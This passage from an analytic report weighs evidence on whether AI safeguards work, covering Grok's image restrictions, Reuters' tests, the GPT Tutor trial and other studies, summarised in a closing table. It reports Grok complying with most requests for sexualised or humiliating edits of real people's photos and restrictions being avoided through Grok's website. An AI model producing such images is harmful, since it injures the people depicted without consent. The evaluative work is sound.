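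The change in users could also explain the fall. Verified users made 22% of the images before the first restriction and nearly all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' images had always been revealing, about 65% of other users' images must have been revealing before the restriction, and removing those users would account for the entire fall. That would be a surprisingly large difference between the two groups. AI Forensics could check this by calculating the percentage of verified users' images in its first sample that were revealing.

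Whatever the cause, far fewer such images appeared on Grok's public account. Their share fell, and so did the total number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. Some of the remaining difference may come from how images were labeled, since Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The restrictions worked much less well outside the public account. For Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine reporters gave the Grok chatbot photos of themselves and their colleagues and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January, but chance alone would produce a gap that large at least one time in ten. Reuters couldn't tell whether anything had changed. The test shows how much was still possible, but the reporters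 have no results from before the restrictions, so it can't show what the restrictions prevented. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time, so a stricter safeguard was feasible.

Other checks found similar gaps. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok on 19 January and found that most depicted nudity or sexual activity. It also found that users could avoid the restrictions by going to Grok's own website (Euronews, 2026). TechSpot (2026) cites tests by The Verge in which people in the UK could still make such edits through X itself. Months later, Wired found sexualised deepfakes of famous women among Grok's public creations, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

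None of these checks shows how many users moved from the public account to the website. That would require counts of the images made in each place before and after January, which only xAI has. The move to private images could still have reduced harm, because Grok's public replies often put the altered picture under the victim's post. But a victim whose picture circulates in a private group may never know about it, and no outside count will include it.

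### Randomised trials

No major chatbot company appears to have published a randomised or staggered test of a safeguard that measures harm to users. The closest example comes from a school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether a chatbot with safeguards would stop students from using it as a crutch. (The journal PNAS published the study in 2025.)

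Nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey took part, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised maths with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as textbooks. Everyone then took an exam without help. PsyPost gives the results relative to the control group:

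| Group | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The safeguards prevented most or all of the harm that the ordinary chatbot did to learning. Random assignment makes other explanations unlikely, though the study can't separate the effect of the hints from that of the teachers' input. "No significant difference" also doesn't rule out a small loss.

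Measuring a chatbot's effect only while people are using it can be misleading. GPT Base clearly improved students' practice scores, but its users learned less than students who had no chatbot. Ratings of ChatGPT's replies to distressed users could be misleading in the same way, because a reply that clinicians rate highly may not help the person who reads it.

Trials that look for changes in people's lives or behaviour have often found none. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Neither the text or voice format nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The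 trial didn't test a safeguard, but it did measure emotional dependence, which OpenAI's October update was meant to reduce.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) tested a chatbot as a mitigation. The researchers recruited people who had posted toxic comments in online communities and randomly assigned some of them to talk with the chatbot about their behavior. The others had also agreed to take part but had no such conversation. Over the following month, the two groups did not differ significantly in how toxic their comments were, how often moderators removed them or any other outcome. Without the control group, any drop in toxicity after an unusually angry week could have been mistaken for an effect of the chatbot.

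Self-reports can be just as misleading. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flags replies that seem overconfident, flattering or otherwise risky. After two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of possible harms, but greater awareness didn't necessarily lead to a discernible change in behaviour. The study had no comparison group, and people who know they are testing a safety tool may feel they ought to report a benefit.

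### The cases side by side

| Case | Comparison | Strongest conclusion the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October 2025 update | Model versions, in traffic and on tests | Replies probably improved. Effect on users unknown. |
| Safety summaries | Internal tests with and without the updates | Replies improved on hard tests. Effect in real use unknown. |
| TikTok's 2020 policy | Three months before and after, no other platform | None about the policy's effect. |
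| Take It Down Act and MrDeepfakes shutdown | Synthetic control on three other sites | Activity on those sites probably rose. Total unknown. |
| Grok restrictions | Outside samples before and after | Revealing images on the public account fell sharply. Cause partly unclear, total unknown. |
| Safety Nudges | Users' reports, no comparison group | Users felt more aware. No sign of a general change in behaviour. |
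| *Taming Toxic Talk* | Randomised control group | No detectable effect on toxic posting. |
| GPT Tutor | Randomised groups | Safeguards prevented most or all of the loss of learning among these students. |
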